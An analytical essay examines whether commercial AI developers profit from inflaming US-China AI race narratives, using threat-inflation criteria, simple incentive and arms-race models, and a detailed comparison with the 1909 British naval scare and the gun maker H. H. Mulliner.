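# Do commercial AI developers have incentives to inflame international race narratives?

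## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems tell the American government that the United States is competing with China for the lead in AI, and that losing would be dangerous. Critics answer that these companies profit from the alarm and so have a reason to stir it up. Private arms makers faced the same accusation in the years around the First World War, and people who worry about AI companies often compare them to those arms makers.

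On 11 May 1906 H. H. Mulliner, manager of the British gun maker Coventry Ordnance Works, sent a warning to the Admiralty, which ran the Royal Navy. According to the historian Matthew Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare*, Mulliner reported that Krupp, the German navy's main supplier of heavy guns, was greatly enlarging its works at Essen. A letter of that date, quoted in the newspaper report *German Gun-Making* in June 1909, put Krupp's future output at "far in excess of the whole capacity of Britain". On 14 May 2026 the AI company Anthropic gave a similar warning in its essay *2028* (2026), which said that if Washington did not act, Chinese laboratories, already close behind the American ones, could draw level within two years or even overtake them.

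In both cases a company described a foreign rival's growing strength to a government that could respond, and the rival was also the company's business competitor. The 1906 letter raised the possibility that Krupp meant to capture the world's arms trade. Anthropic complains that Chinese laboratories copy American models.

### The terms

A race narrative is the claim that rival states are competing for a decisive lead in a technology or weapon, and that falling behind would be dangerous. Either part can be true without the other, since a rival may pursue a lead that would matter little or ignore one that would matter a great deal. Not everyone who makes the claim likes the word "race". Anthropic objects that it suggests a finish line, after which one side has won for good, and prefers to speak of a competition. Its essay still counts as a race narrative here because it contains both parts of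 the claim.

Threat inflation means presenting a danger as greater, nearer or more certain than the available evidence supports, whether or not the speaker believes it. Ordinary caution can look much the same from outside. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, a study of the American case for invading Iraq, offers four signs that separate the two, any one of which is enough:

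- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible;
- a steady run of worst-case assertions about matters that have little to do with one another;
- a lower standard of proof for alarming intelligence than for reassuring intelligence;
- circular reasoning, as when officials treated Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions.

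People can still disagree about what these signs show. Seligmann finds that the Admiralty of 1909 always put the worst interpretation on news from Germany, but he judges that its leaders were probably just being prudent. Kaufmann's second sign would not clearly count against them either, because nearly all their fears concerned one subject, German shipbuilding.

A frontier developer is a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. Other technology companies join the same debates with different interests. One such debate is over American export controls, which legally limit the sale of listed goods, such as advanced AI chips, to certain countries. The chipmaker Nvidia has called these controls "misguided", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, while Anthropic wants them tightened. A question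 about incentives therefore needs a narrower term than "the AI industry".

A state contract is a government's agreement to pay a company for goods or services. Its ceiling is the most the government may pay, which can be far more than it actually pays. The "up to $10b" that Transformer reports for the software company Palantir's Pentagon contracts is a ceiling.

The ask is the specific decision a company wants from government when it makes a claim, such as a contract, a subsidy, an export ban or a lighter rule. In March 2025, for instance, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, argued that beating China mattered too much for copyright law to restrict the data AI makers use, as Axios reported in *OpenAI's Chris Lehane* (2025). He used a warning about China to ask for a decision on copyright. A company can rarely profit from a warning unless someone else makes a decision in its favor,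 and the ask identifies that decision.

### Five claims inside one accusation

"They frightened the government to make money" sounds like a single charge. It contains five:

- Incentive: the firm would gain from alarm.
- Conduct: the firm spread alarm.
- Insincerity: the firm did not believe what it said.
- Inaccuracy: what it said was wrong.
- Effect: governments armed or legislated because of it.

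Writers on both periods often move between these ideas without separating them. The campaign group Arming All Sides, in *Mulliner & The Big Navy Scare*, says Mulliner was worried about slack work at Coventry (incentive), sent his warning (conduct), made claims that were "entirely false" (inaccuracy) and set off massive naval spending (effect). It leaves readers to infer that he was insincere. A critique of the AI race that *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes at length similarly calls the narrative largely a fiction, says that many prominent promoters stand to benefit, and adds that the story increasingly serves to justify policies that favour AI companies. The passage does not claim that the promoters disbelieve the narrative.

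Incentive is the easiest of the five to establish, but it proves the least. It can be shown from a firm's order book, the share of its revenue that comes from the state, and what a change of law would save it or cost its competitors, without knowing anyone's motives. There is also a general reason to expect such incentives around defence. A chapter on threat inflation from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues that expansive foreign policies spread their costs thinly while concentrating their benefits on a few, who then promote themselves by inflating threats. This explains why some parties have an interest in alarm, but it doesn't show that a particular company has inflated threats. A full account of a company's incentive would also subtract whatever the company loses from alarm.

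Evidence of conduct includes letters, testimony, advertisements and payments. It must name the speaker and, if someone else paid for the speech, link the speaker to whoever paid. *China becomes a scapegoat for US data center backlash* (Capelouto, 2026) relays a *WIRED* report that a group backed by technology figures paid influencers to make videos casting China as a technological threat. This is evidence of the group's conduct, but someone would have to trace the money to a particular frontier developer before it could count as evidence of that developer's conduct.

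Conduct also has to mean a company's whole record, because selected quotations can make almost any company seem to favor either conflict or cooperation. Statements by Lehane alone could support either impression. In *Special Edition*, an essay of advice to candidates in the 2026 elections, he wrote that the United States must keep winning the AI race with China. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026) reports that in May 2026, hours before the American and Chinese presidents met, he said OpenAI would support a global AI governance body with China as a member.

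Insincerity is much harder to prove, because it takes private words or actions that contradict the public ones. Seligmann carries out a proper test, although on the Admiralty's leaders and not on Mulliner. He compares their public alarm with a private letter from one admiral to another, the diary of the director of naval intelligence, and assessments printed only for use inside the navy, and he finds the same belief in all of them. He also gives weight to what people risked by voicing alarm. Reginald McKenna, the minister in charge of the navy, had built his career on cutting spending, and he risked that reputation by demanding more battleships.

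Outsiders have nothing comparable for AI companies, and a listener's impression is a poor substitute. Transformer, citing the *New Yorker*, reports that in 2017 OpenAI's Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched a Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive tasks. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. The official may well have been right, but that would not show whether Altman believed the claim.

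Showing that a claim about a rival is inaccurate requires independent evidence about the rival and a decision about which part of the claim to test. Seligmann concludes that in 1909 the Admiralty was right that Germany had promised contracts for warships ahead of schedule, but wrong to infer that the ships would be finished early. The parts of claims about China also need separate checks. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers are not aiming at AGI. If so, anyone who describes Beijing as racing for AGI is mistaken, but that does not settle how close Chinese models are to American ones. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that Anthropic said in July 2026 that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap. Researchers can check that statement by testing the models, but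 they cannot yet check a forecast about who will write the world's rules in 2028.

The second choice about accuracy is whether to judge a claim by what a careful person could have known at the time or by what later turned out to be true. Threat inflation is judged by what could have been known, so whether a prediction came true does not determine whether it was inflated.

A firm's warning has an effect only if a decision would have gone differently without it. A later rise in the budget is not enough. Mulliner's letters, whatever else they accomplished, did not bring the Admiralty its first news of the danger. The Admiralty knew in 1905, a year before he wrote, that Krupp was extending its works, and when he sent more information in July 1908, the director of naval intelligence noted that it merely confirmed earlier reports.

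*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that China, even if it is not racing now, may feel compelled to start if the race narrative takes hold. That would make the claims harder to keep apart, because a company's statement that was false when made would have helped cause the race it described, and anyone who checked it later would credit the company with foresight.

### How an honest warning can pay

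Mulliner was right about the central fact of his 1906 letter. Between 1903 and 1908 Krupp spent more than 28 million marks enlarging its Essen plant, which grew by an average of 5.2 acres a year. If the Admiralty had responded by ordering more guns from Coventry, it would have paid only for the guns, so Coventry would have earned the same money whether the warning was true or false, sincere or cynical.

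Captain Henry Jackson, the Controller of the Navy, seems to have understood this. He wrote on Mulliner's letter, "A confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." An incentive by itself can justify little more than checking a claim more carefully, and it doesn't justify assuming the claim is false.

Sincerity also does little to protect people from the influence of incentives. Somebody who thinks AI will decide the balance of power between nations has an obvious reason to found or join an AI company, and will then be paid partly for acting on that belief. People also tend to be less critical of arguments that suit them. Transformer acknowledges that some people who promote the race story believe it while others want contracts, looser regulation or investment returns, but one person can easily have both motives.

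### Why the arms trade, and where the comparison strains

Critics make a charge against AI companies that resembles an older one against arms manufacturers. In Article 8 of the League of Nations Covenant, reproduced in the British official file *Arms Traffic Convention*, the member states agreed that private manufacture of munitions was "open to grave objections". (Private manufacture was the usual term between the wars for arms-making by companies instead of state arsenals.) Witnesses before a British Royal Commission later argued that arms firms created war scares to sell more arms (Arming All Sides, *The Arms Trade on Trial*, 2014). On AI, *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) reviews a literature in which critics say that the narrative exaggerates China's abilities and promotes the commercial interests of technology firms and defence contractors.

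The older charge is somewhat less well proven than its reputation suggests. In 1921 a League of Nations commission drew up a famous list of objections to private arms-making, which many people mistook for findings. A Foreign Office minister told the House of Commons in Hansard (1926), the record of its debates, that the report only listed objections and expressed no opinion on their force. In Hansard (1934), the Foreign Secretary, Sir John Simon, was asked about the evidence of bribery that the League had supposedly heard. He replied that he could find no reference to any such evidence, and he blamed a widely circulated pamphlet for the confusion.

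What makes the arms trade worth studying anyway is that historians can now read the private papers. The main episodes and inquiries are:

- the British naval scare, 1909;
- the League of Nations commission's report on private manufacture, 1921;
- the US Senate's Nye Committee, 1934–36;
- the British Royal Commission on the private manufacture of arms, 1935–36;
- the arms race of the Cold War, from the late 1940s to 1991.

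None of them closely matches AI. Frontier developers sell mostly to civilians, whereas only navies bought turrets for twelve-inch guns. The trade journal *Engineering*, quoted in *German Gun-Making*, explained that the mountings needed special pits and machinery that merchant work did not require, and asked why private firms should pay for these without a guarantee of steady orders. A data centre can serve a bank or a student as readily as a ministry, so a frontier developer depends far less on frightened governments than a maker of gun mountings did. Palantir and the data company Scale AI, which both pressed for a bigger Pentagon AI budget to counter China, are more like the gun makers.

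AI developers also tend to seek changes to rules more than weapons purchases. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments and companies use the arms-race story mainly to oppose safety regulation. Anthropic, by contrast, wants tighter restrictions on chips, but its requests are also mostly for rules and enforcement. One exception to the pattern is Lehane's (2026) letter to congressional leaders, which urged the government to secure a dedicated supply of computing power for running frontier models and compared it to the Strategic Petroleum Reserve. This is a request for a government purchase, as Mulliner's was, although the letter refers to "adversaries" and does not name China. When a company asks for a rule instead, no contract records what it gained, so the benefit does not appear in procurement data.

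Finally, few AI developers sell to both sides. An arms maker with customers in two hostile countries could gain from each one's fear of the other. Shorten writes in *International Bankers, Postwar Settlement, and the Progressive Party of 1924* that the Nye Committee concentrated on the munitions industry's part in fuelling wars in South America and rearming Germany. Anthropic, by contrast, refuses access to its models from China and to companies anywhere that are majority-owned by entities based in China, as its representative Chhabra (2025) told the Senate. A developer that has given up the Chinese market can gain only from fear on its own side, though it may gain twice if the government also holds back its Chinese competitors.

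## How a supplier can profit from its customer's fear of a rival

A supplier that warns its customer about a rival spends something now in the hope of a favourable decision later. It gains from raising alarm when

s × V × Δp > c + L

- V is the value of the ask to everyone who would profit from it, such as the profit on an order or the money a lighter rule would save.
- s is the share of V that goes to this firm.
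- Δp ("delta p") is how much the firm's claim raises the probability that the government agrees.
- c is the cost of the campaign.
- L is what the firm expects to lose by it: foreign customers, its credibility with officials, or some of its freedom, if the government decides that so dangerous a product needs tighter state control.

In a hypothetical case, a government is considering a £1 billion order for gun mountings, on which the makers would earn a 10 per cent profit, so V is £100 million. One firm expects 30 per cent of the work. It spends £400,000 on a campaign about a rival navy and expects to lose £600,000 in foreign sales. If the campaign raises the chance of an order from 40 to 45 per cent, the firm's expected profit rises by 0.3 × £100 million × 0.05, or £1.5 million, against a cost of £1 million. The firm would break even if the chance rose by only 3.3 percentage points. Using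 the full contract price for V would overstate the firm's gain tenfold.

The government will probably refuse even after this campaign, so a failed campaign doesn't show that the firm had no reason to run it. The truth of the warning affects the firm's incentive only indirectly, because a false claim may be harder to support (a smaller Δp) or may embarrass the firm later (a larger L).

When a company asks for lighter rules, as in the race arguments that Abiri describes, V is mostly the cost of the rules it escapes. V can also be existing business that the company fears losing. The Cato Institute's *Alarums and Excursions* points out that interests tied to a threat outlive it, and may exaggerate it more as it fades because their own position is then at risk.

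### Why many suppliers stay quiet

In the example, the other makers would collect 70 per cent of the profit without paying for the campaign. The economist Mancur Olson described this problem in *The Logic of Collective Action*, on which the Cato Institute chapter draws. People tend not to pay for a benefit they will receive anyway, so groups provide too little of it. If the firm's share were 10 per cent instead of 30, it would gain £500,000 from a campaign that still cost it £1 million, so it would do better not to campaign. Yet ten such firms together would gain £5 million from the same campaign.

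A trade association can solve this problem by charging each of the ten firms £100,000, provided that it can make them all pay. Olson gives a similar answer for small groups, which enforce participation and reserve some benefits for members. The theory fits arms makers imperfectly, because they share an interest in the government deciding to buy but compete for the order once it has decided.

A firm with idle machinery has a stronger motive to raise alarm than a busy one. It is already paying for the machinery, so more of the price of a new order is profit, and it can start work while its competitors are still finishing other jobs. Alarm should therefore come mostly from associations, dominant suppliers and firms short of work. If Coventry Ordnance Works was as short of work as Mulliner's critics say, it belongs in the last group.

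Each taxpayer would save so little by opposing the order that it isn't worth finding out whether the danger is real, and few people outside government could find out anyway. According to the Cato Institute chapter, the argument is likely to be more balanced when a policy's costs are concentrated as well as its benefits. Export controls on AI chips seem closer to this case, since Nvidia could lose sales and has the means to object.

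### What a wary buyer does with the warning

Governments know that suppliers want orders, as the Admiralty did when it sought confirmation of Mulliner's news from a disinterested source. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models how much an informed but biased adviser can tell a listener who understands the bias. It considers what economists call cheap talk, in which messages are free to send and the listener cannot verify them. In the model, the adviser can credibly report only a range in which the truth lies, and the message is generally more informative when the two sides' interests are closer.

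In a simple version, again with invented figures, the danger from a rival is equally likely to be any level from 0 to 100. The government wants to spend an amount equal to the danger, and the supplier always wants it to spend 10 more. If the government believed exact figures, the supplier would add 10 to each one, so the government stops believing them. The supplier can credibly convey only whether the danger is above or below 30. The government then spends the midpoint of the range it is told, which is 15 for "below" and 65 for "above". When the danger is exactly 30, the supplier wants spending of 40, which is equally far from 15 and 65, so it has no reason to prefer either message. If the supplier wanted 25 or more in extra spending, even this crude message would convey nothing.

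The government in this example spends 50 on average, the same as it would have spent with no advice. Because it knows the supplier is biased, it learns less from the advice but doesn't spend more on average, and a supplier who knows that the danger is 80 cannot convey that number. The supplier therefore gains nothing on average from words alone if the buyer fully understands its motives. To make Δp positive, it needs a buyer who underestimates its interest or doesn't know who is really speaking, or it needs evidence that the buyer can check, such as Krupp's new workshops.

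Defence contractors often hide their role in warning of threats. Because they are "too obviously biased to make compelling Cassandras", as the Cato Institute chapter puts it, they leave detailed talk of danger to officers, politicians and experts whom they fund. They sponsor studies by nominally independent analysts, make campaign contributions and spread factories across electoral districts. According to the chapter, the local jobs are far more influential than the contributions, and members of Congress press for those jobs themselves. This suggests that contractors have less control over politicians than critics usually imply.

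Discounting can also fail when everybody knows what the speaker wants. In *The Strategy of Manipulating Conflict*, Baliga and Sjöström model two leaders, A and B, who each choose a hawkish or a peaceful policy without knowing the other's leanings. A third party, who openly wants A to be hawkish, knows A's leanings and can make a public statement. When each leader grows more hawkish out of fear that the other will be, the third party can set off a spiral. It speaks up when A is a moderate who would stay peaceful unless frightened. B becomes more hawkish in response, and A, who learns nothing from the statement itself, follows because of what B is now likely to do.

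Even the provocateur's silence does damage in this model, because B infers from it that A is not an easily frightened moderate. Removing the provocateur would make every kind of leader better off, including A's hawks. A supplier only partly resembles the provocateur, because the provocateur wants B to stay peaceful, whereas an arms maker might welcome a rival who arms. Few companies also know their own government's intentions as well as the provocateur knows A's. The result disappears, too, if a leader tends to back down when the other turns hawkish. Still, it means that a government's private scepticism about a company may not prevent the harm if the rival government also hears the company's speeches.

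### Why public debate does not always correct the claim

Democratic debate is supposed to expose exaggeration, and the literature on threat inflation mostly asks why it sometimes doesn't. Kaufmann gives five reasons for its failure before the Iraq war:

- officials redefined the issue, from containing a regional aggressor to preventing an attack on the United States;
- they controlled the intelligence and chose which parts to publish;
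- the presidency gave their claims an authority that outside critics lacked;
- the press, independent experts and the opposition failed to check them;
- the attacks of September 11 had created an atmosphere of crisis.

He considers the first four to be permanent features of American politics. Other scholars disagree about the causes. *Militarized Patriotism* (2007) emphasises the silencing of the majority opposition in early 2002 and rejects both executive power and public fear as the explanation for the Iraq War. In *Selling the Market Short* (2005), Krebs and Kaufmann also offer competing accounts of the same debate.

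The sellers in that case were officials, so it applies only partly to companies. No AI developer can classify an inconvenient report or speak with a president's authority. Developers do know more than most officials about what their own unreleased models can do, which gives them some of the same advantage on that subject, though not on Beijing's intentions. *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics* (Rosenberg, 2025) describes a long tradition in both American parties of persuading through fear, with China as one of two examples. Where politicians are already warning about China, a company's own contribution to Δp may be small and will certainly be hard to measure.

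### Alarm without deceit

People can exaggerate a threat without saying anything false. The Cato Institute chapter gives the example of warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling true stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The beginner would then greatly overestimate the risk.

A supplier can also skew a whole debate by choosing which analysts to publicise. Suppose five analysts estimate that a rival will have 15, 17, 20, 23 and 25 warships, and their average, 20, is correct. If the supplier pays to publicise only the two highest estimates, the public hears an average of 24, which is 20 per cent too high, even though every analyst has said what he believes. The supplier may not think it has distorted anything, since it supported the people whose work it found most convincing.

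Careers select people in much the same way, even without a sponsor. The chapter observes that people who study weapons for a living are more likely than most to think weapons are useful. An analyst who reports that a danger has passed can expect fewer invitations to testify. The chapter calls the result "selective speech, not necessarily dishonesty". Motivated belief, the habit of going easy on arguments that suit one's interests, then adds to the effect. People may also lean this way more generally. Abiri cites work by Daniel Kahneman and Jonathan Renshon, in a 2009 volume edited by Trevor Thrall and Jane Cramer, on systematic biases towards competitive strategies.

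The Cato Institute chapter argues that nations misjudge threats mainly because leaders deliberately mislead the public, and that scholars prefer to talk of misperception partly because it makes their own expertise seem the cure. But its evidence concerns American foreign policy in general. At any particular company, the same alarming speech could come from a cynic, a believer, or a believer who was chosen for holding that belief, and it is impossible to tell which from the speech alone.

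### How small errors grow

An exaggeration of 20 per cent may sound harmless. Whether it is depends on how strongly each side reacts to the other, a problem that the British physicist and Quaker Lewis Fry Richardson tried to capture in a pair of equations after serving with an ambulance unit in the First World War. Florida State University's *Richardsonian Models of War Psychology* sets them out as

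dx/dt = ky − αx + g

dy/dt = lx − βy + h

where x and y are the two sides' levels of arms and dx/dt and dy/dt are the rates at which they change. The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each side responds to the other's arms, α and β measure the fatigue and expense of keeping up its own, and g and h stand for grievances that would make it arm even against an unarmed neighbour.

If α and β equal 1 and both sides have the same k and g, arms stop changing when x = ky + g and y = kx + g. With k = 0.5 and g = 10, each side settles at 20.

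Suppose one side overestimates the other's arms by 20 per cent. It sees 24 where there are 20, and raises its own arms to 22. The other side, which estimates correctly, responds to this real increase by going to 21. The first side then sees 25.2 and goes to 22.6, and so on until they settle at about 22.9 and 21.4. Anyone who later checked the false estimate of 24 would find that the rival had been arming. If both sides make the same error, each reacts to 1.2 times the other's real strength, so k is in effect 0.6 and both settle at 25.

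The damage grows quickly when the two sides are more reactive:

| k | Both see accurately | One overestimates by 20% (that side, then the other) | Both overestimate by 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 22.9 and 21.4 | 25 |
| 0.8 | 50 | 84.5 and 77.6 | 250 |
| 0.9 | 100 | 742.9 and 678.6 | no limit |

The last entry has no limit because it breaks the model's stability condition. Arms levels stabilise only if αβ is greater than kl, which here means the product of the two sides' reactions must be less than 1. With k = 0.9 and a mutual overestimate of 20 per cent, each side's reaction becomes 1.08 and arms grow forever. An unstable pair can race even if neither side has a grievance, and Richardson thought that much of what people blame on aggressive intentions "is really only defensiveness".

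Errors of this size are easy to imagine with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* argues that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that estimates of its abilities are often far off. *A mathematical model of arm races* (2025) accounts for this problem by tracking each side's true and estimated strength separately.

None of this shows that real arms races follow the equations. Richardson himself said they described what people would do "if they did not stop to think". He tested them on the defence budgets of France, Russia, Germany and Austria, which together rose from £199.2 million in 1909 to £289.0 million in 1913. He found a "marvelously good fit", but he was fitting a straight line to only four points. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, explains that even a good fit proves little, because spending can grow exponentially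 for purely internal reasons, such as pressure from a military-industrial complex, without either side reacting to the other. Researchers can also choose among so many measures, time lags and control variables that a determined one will find a version that confirms what he already believed. Most surveys find limited evidence for stable equations of this kind. India and Pakistan looked like an exception from 1962 to 1997, but the pattern seems to have broken down at about the time both became nuclear powers.

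### The opposite error

The equations also leave out any decision to attack, a limitation that matters more for judging warnings. Underestimating a rival therefore never does harm in the model. If both sides in the first example underestimated each other by 20 per cent, they would settle at 16.7 instead of 20 and simply save the difference.

The political scientist Robert Jervis described both dangers in 1976, and MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"* summarises his account. In the spiral model, a state threatens or punishes another, believing this will improve its behaviour. The other state instead becomes frightened or angry and acts more aggressively. The first state concludes that it was too mild, and two countries with minor differences can end up at war. In the deterrence model, a state makes the mistake of conceding. The other state takes the concession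 for weakness, demands more, and then ignores a final warning that turns out to be serious.

The two models imply opposite policies, so the choice between them depends on the rival. According to the MIT OpenCourseWare notes, firmness is safest against a state that has large hidden aims and knows it, because such a state will read any concession as fear. Concessions are also riskier when the rival is strong, its demands are illegitimate, or its gains would help it take more. Threats against a state that only wants security are likely to produce the hostility they were meant to prevent. The notes also describe an intermediate type, the aggressor that doesn't see itself as one, such as Wilhelmine Germany, and suggest that conciliation may be safer with such states.

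In the models that Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2025) present in *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding*, public misperceptions eventually give way to cooperation, while private ones can trap the two sides in conflict. This is a reason to make estimates of a rival's strength public, including those that companies supply.

Companies can also have a commercial interest in understating a threat. The Cato Institute chapter notes that export industries may play down a danger if the response would lose them a market. A response may also never happen if it imposes heavy costs on a few firms while spreading the benefit across everyone. A company with large sales in the rival country can use the same inequality to work out what reassuring people about the threat is worth to it.

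## The British naval scare of 1909

In March 1909 the British government told Parliament that Germany might soon have almost as many dreadnoughts as Britain. Dreadnoughts were large new battleships named after HMS *Dreadnought*, launched in 1906. Politicians usually counted the new battle cruisers as dreadnoughts too. The government at first committed to four more that year but ended up ordering eight. Critics of the arms trade cite this case more than any other, because a manufacturer with idle machinery had been warning about Germany for three years.

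### The campaigners' version

Arming All Sides begins with the Liberals, who took office at the end of 1905 promising social reform and then cut the shipbuilding programme. Coventry Ordnance Works had invested in plant for heavy guns, but the orders went to its larger competitors, Vickers and Armstrong. Mulliner kept issuing warnings after his letter of May 1906, and on 3 March 1909 the Prime Minister, Herbert Asquith, received him at 10 Downing Street. Mulliner said that the great acceleration in German arms-making was now a fact.

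Ten days later the government published naval estimates that were £2.8 million higher. They provided for four dreadnoughts, with four more to follow if German shipbuilding justified them. The Conservative MP George Wyndham coined the slogan "We want eight and we won't wait", and on 26 July the Commons approved the second four by 290 votes to 98.

Most of this happened, but some of the links between the events are guesses. Arming All Sides says that McKenna, the navy minister, gave Sir Edward Grey, the Foreign Secretary, information "probably from Mulliner", which Grey then presented to Asquith. Seligmann quotes a letter from McKenna to Asquith that makes very similar points, and traces the intelligence mainly to people other than Mulliner.

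The campaigners also emphasize a meeting on 24 February between Mulliner and Admiral Charles Ottley, whom they call director of naval intelligence and a former employee of Armstrong. According to Lloyd-Jones and Lewis's *Armaments Firms, the State Procurement System, and the Naval Industrial Complex*, Ottley had left naval intelligence in 1908 and did not join Armstrong until 1913.

### What the Admiralty knew before Mulliner reached Downing Street

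A dreadnought's guns and turrets took longer to make than its hull, so anyone estimating how fast Germany could build had to know Krupp's capacity. Krupp often let foreign officers tour its works, and the British naval attaché in Berlin, Captain Reginald Allenby, toured them in June 1905. His report has not survived, but an American attaché who visited soon afterwards noticed expansion everywhere, and Seligmann thinks Allenby must have seen it too. McKenna gave Parliament a slightly later date, saying the Admiralty first learned of the extensions early in 1906 (Ashburton Guardian, 1909).

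Allenby's successor, Commander Philip Dumas, visited Essen in 1906 and 1907 and learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square metres each for German government orders alone. By July 1908 Captain Slade, the director of naval intelligence, believed that Germany could lay down eight or nine battleships a year. The Admiralty had recently put Britain's maximum at six.

None of this caused a panic, since a country may not intend to use its factories at full capacity. McKenna said in Hansard (1909) that in the winter of 1907–8 the Admiralty knew of the expansion but had no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of its timetable. German law assigned each ship to a year, and the navy was not supposed to order the 1909–10 ships before 1 April 1909.

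On 13 October 1908 a Berlin newspaper reported that two of those orders had already gone out. Captain Herbert Heath, who had replaced Dumas, confirmed the story. He later reported that Schichau, a private yard in Danzig, was collecting materials for a battleship, and the yard refused to let him in.

By 15 January 1909 the Sea Lords, the admirals on the navy's governing board, had signed a statement affirming that Germany was speeding up its warship building. They made it known that they would resign together if the government ignored them. Four days later one of them, Sir Alfred Winsloe, wrote privately that Germany would have 17 dreadnoughts by April 1912 and might have 21. The figures that alarmed Parliament in March were therefore circulating in the Admiralty six weeks before Mulliner visited Downing Street.

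### The arms maker the Admiralty trusted

The Admiralty wanted independent confirmation of Heath's reports and got it from Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer who had become a director of Vickers. He had collected intelligence for the navy for years, both on business trips and on journeys he made at its request. He set off for Germany in late February 1909.

In Hamburg the shipbuilder Blohm und Voss showed him the commercial part of its yard, from which he could see the rest. He reported that it had laid down no warships beyond those already known, but was assembling materials for another and hurrying work on a ship that occupied a slip. At Danzig, the Schichau yard turned him away, so he walked out on the frozen water in front of it. On a slip that a small cruiser had just left, he saw the keel of a large battleship, more than a month before the navy was due to order it. He later reported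 that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, an ingredient of armour plate, for the second half of 1909. The main British arms firms together used about that much in a year.

Sir Vincent Baddeley, a senior Admiralty official, recalled in 1935 that Heath and Dawson had been the most important sources. Yet Dawson's firm had at least as much to gain from alarm as Mulliner's. The Admiralty bought all its twelve-inch gun mountings from Vickers and Armstrong and had been talking to both about increasing output. According to Hansard (1909), both firms ordered extensions to their plant that February, the month Dawson left for Germany. McKenna explained in Hansard's *Supply of Gun Mountings* that contractors did this knowing orders would follow.

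Seligmann presumes that the Admiralty trusted Dawson because of his naval background. It also already preferred his firm. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis write that in 1906, the year of Mulliner's first letter, the Admiralty tried to keep its gun contracts for Armstrong and Vickers until the Treasury ruled that Coventry must be allowed to compete. Officials were right that Mulliner had an interest in what he told them, but they do not seem to have treated Dawson's claims with the same suspicion.

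Dawson's reports still look honest. He volunteered that Hamburg had laid down no extra warships, which he probably would not have done if he had only wanted to sell guns. An Argentine commission that had toured German yards also told the Admiralty that work on one battleship had begun four months earlier, although its official order was still a month away.

Dawson wrote to McKenna on 1 March, and Admiral Sir John Fisher, the navy's professional head, passed on the Argentine report the next day. Mulliner saw Asquith on 3 March. Because three alarming reports arrived in three days, the rise in the estimates soon after Mulliner's visit is weak evidence of his influence.

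### Forecasts and outcomes

McKenna presented the estimates on 16 March. He explained that a year earlier the government had expected Germany to have nine dreadnoughts by the spring of 1911 (Hansard, 1909). It now thought Germany might have 13 in 1911, and 17 by April 1912 if it hurried the next group as well. Arthur Balfour, the leader of the opposition, based his argument on a higher figure, 21, and offered 25 as a possibility, though Arming All Sides states that he insisted on 25.

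| Estimate | German dreadnoughts | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Published programme, as the British read it | 13 | spring 1912 |
| McKenna, if Germany accelerated | 17 | April 1912 |
| Balfour's main forecast | 21 | April 1912 |
| Balfour's extreme case | 25 | April 1912 |
| Germany's own declaration | 13 | end of 1912 |
| Completed, according to Seligmann | 10 | spring 1912 |

Arming All Sides gives the final figure as nine. The difference probably comes from the date of the count. Germany had told Grey that its next two ships would not begin trials before April 1912, so a count in March could be lower than one later in the spring. On either figure, even the less alarming forecast of 13 was too high, and McKenna's 17 exceeded the count of ten by 70 per cent. Germany did reach 17 later. Lloyd-Jones and Lewis cite a 1914 cabinet memorandum in which Winston Churchill, by then head of the Admiralty,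 counted that many.

### How two early contracts became a fleet

At the end of March 1909 Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, admitted to the Reichstag that he had promised two shipbuilding contracts the previous autumn, one to Schichau for the future *Oldenburg* and one to Blohm und Voss for the future *Goeben*. He said he had done it to get a better price, that the firms would receive nothing until the Reichstag voted the money, and that he still expected delivery 36 months after 1 April 1909. He added that if Schichau had begun early, it had done so to avoid dismissing workmen.

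The Admiralty had already heard something similar from its own side. Dumas later wrote that in August 1908 he had told the Admiralty the Germans were starting ships early to give their yards work during a slump. Fisher mentioned the same reason in a letter to McKenna that month. If the explanation was right, some of the activity that frightened London came from a German shipbuilder short of work.

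A series of assumptions turned evidence about two German ships into estimates of many more. Grey explained in Hansard's *Vote of Censure* that the Admiralty had supposed Germany might do for all four ships of the 1909–10 programme what it did for two. Balfour thought Germany had laid down eight dreadnoughts in 1908 and could lay down eight more in 1909.

He also assumed that each ship would take only two years to build, so one begun in November 1908 would be ready in November 1910. German yards actually took 36 to 40 months, which would have made it ready between November 1911 and March 1912. Starting in November instead of April could save five months at most. The mistake about building speed brought the expected completion date forward by another 12 to 16 months, so it did far more to create the danger than the secret orders did.

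Seligmann thinks the mistake arose because British intelligence described German factories accurately but missed what slowed German shipbuilding. The German navy changed designs late and inspected parts late or badly. Almost all its armour came from a combine dominated by Krupp and the Dillingen works, which faced no competition and rarely delivered on time. So Krupp, whose growth had so worried the Admiralty, was helping to delay the German fleet. German boasting also added to the alarm. Balfour quoted the German navy minister's assurance to the Reichstag that "We can build as fast as the English."

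By the end of March the government had better information. Grey told the Commons that Germany had declared it would not have 13 dreadnoughts until the end of 1912, and that its latest ships would take at least three years. He accepted this as an honest statement of intention, but warned that the intention could change. Fisher concluded more bluntly that "we must have a large margin against lying", because Tirpitz had done what he had always denied doing.

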